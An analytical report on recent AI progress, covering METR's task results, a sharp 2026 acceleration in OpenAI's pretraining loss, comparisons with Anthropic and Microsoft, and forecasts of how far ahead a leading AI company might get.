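*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The new results are harder to compare with the old ones because the tasks changed, but they suggest a continuing trend rather than a break.

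### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest recent break is in how well OpenAI's base models predict text. The measure is:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(the probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Lower scores are better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

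Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the score fell as much in the nine months to November as it would have in more than five years at the old rate, which put OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its old trend. This gain came over several models, so it reflects a faster rate of progress rather than a single jump.

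OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI automating its research. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up pre-training. On this account, the company then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the old slope was unusually flat and the new one is unusually steep. From GPT-3.5 to Astra, the score fell by about 0.06 a year on average, far less than the recent rate.

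The test may have exaggerated the break. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the old slope look too flat. But the token change can't explain why the score fell so fast two years later.

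Anthropic's loss curve bends less than OpenAI's. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's losses on a different test, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. By the figures in 机器之心's report, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025. From Mythos in April 2026 to the best internal model in November, it fell by about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times as fast. This probably overstates the speed-up, because it compares a released model with one that is still internal. Anthropic's loss also fell during 2025, while OpenAI's was nearly flat, which supports gw's view that OpenAI had some catching up to do.

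Only Microsoft has published a score that can be compared directly with OpenAI's. Mowshowitz reports that its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, which is 0.058 below Astra's score. That gap equals four and a half months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate, or more than two and a half years at its old rate.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss is not a sevenfold acceleration in ability. 机器之心 lists OpenAI models' losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

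| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because it was later trained to reason. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. METR also found no comparable acceleration in Epoch AI's index when the text-prediction loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster.

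A model's abilities may jump even when its loss improves smoothly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics once their log-perplexity reached about 0.76. But Anthropic was soon proving theorems of similar importance, so the jump did not leave OpenAI as the only company with this ability.

### What forecasters assume about the leader

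The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It assumes that OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind, which is a premise of the story rather than a forecast with a probability. OpenBrain's progress then accelerates because AI automates AI research, not because the company has combined systems from several sciences.

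People disagree about whether events are running ahead of that scenario. Mowshowitz says METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic came several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says AI is far behind the scenario on real work. The length of research tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted. Both could be right, since AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks. Naam also says later updates to the scenario still forecast extremely rapid progress fairly soon, but those updates don't settle how large a lead to expect.

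In 2025, researchers at Forethought guessed that, once AI can do all AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of more than ten years' progress in under a year at about 20%. These estimates are the judgements of a few researchers, not survey results.

Such estimates imply a large lead only if one company starts to accelerate well before the others. With a six-month head start at three times the old pace, it would make progress that used to take 18 months before its rivals began to accelerate. At ten times the old pace, it would make five years' worth. With a two-week head start, it would gain only about five months' worth, even at ten times the old pace. Forethought's probabilities don't cover the length of the head start.

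Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, but he gives no probability. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, so METR's higher estimate surprised even people who follow the subject closely.

Neither these forecasts nor forecasts of when AGI will arrive address whether combining systems from different fields would put one organisation ahead. In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A simple model by Thomas Kwa, published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Both forecasts are about when the first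 system will reach some level, but the lead also depends on when the second one does.

Suppose five companies will each reach AGI at a random time in the next ten years, independently of one another. On average, the first gets there after 20 months and the second 20 months later. Suppose instead that all five depend on the same chips and published research, and reach AGI within two months of each other, with the first again getting there after 20 months on average. A forecaster asked only when AGI will arrive could give the same answer in both cases, even though the leader is nearly two years ahead in the first case and only a few weeks ahead in the second.

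A useful forecasting question would have to specify the measure, the size of the lead and the cause. For instance, forecasters could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2028, one company will be at least 12 months ahead of every rival on Epoch AI's index after merging separately trained specialist models into one. Their forecasts would still cover only models that outsiders can test.
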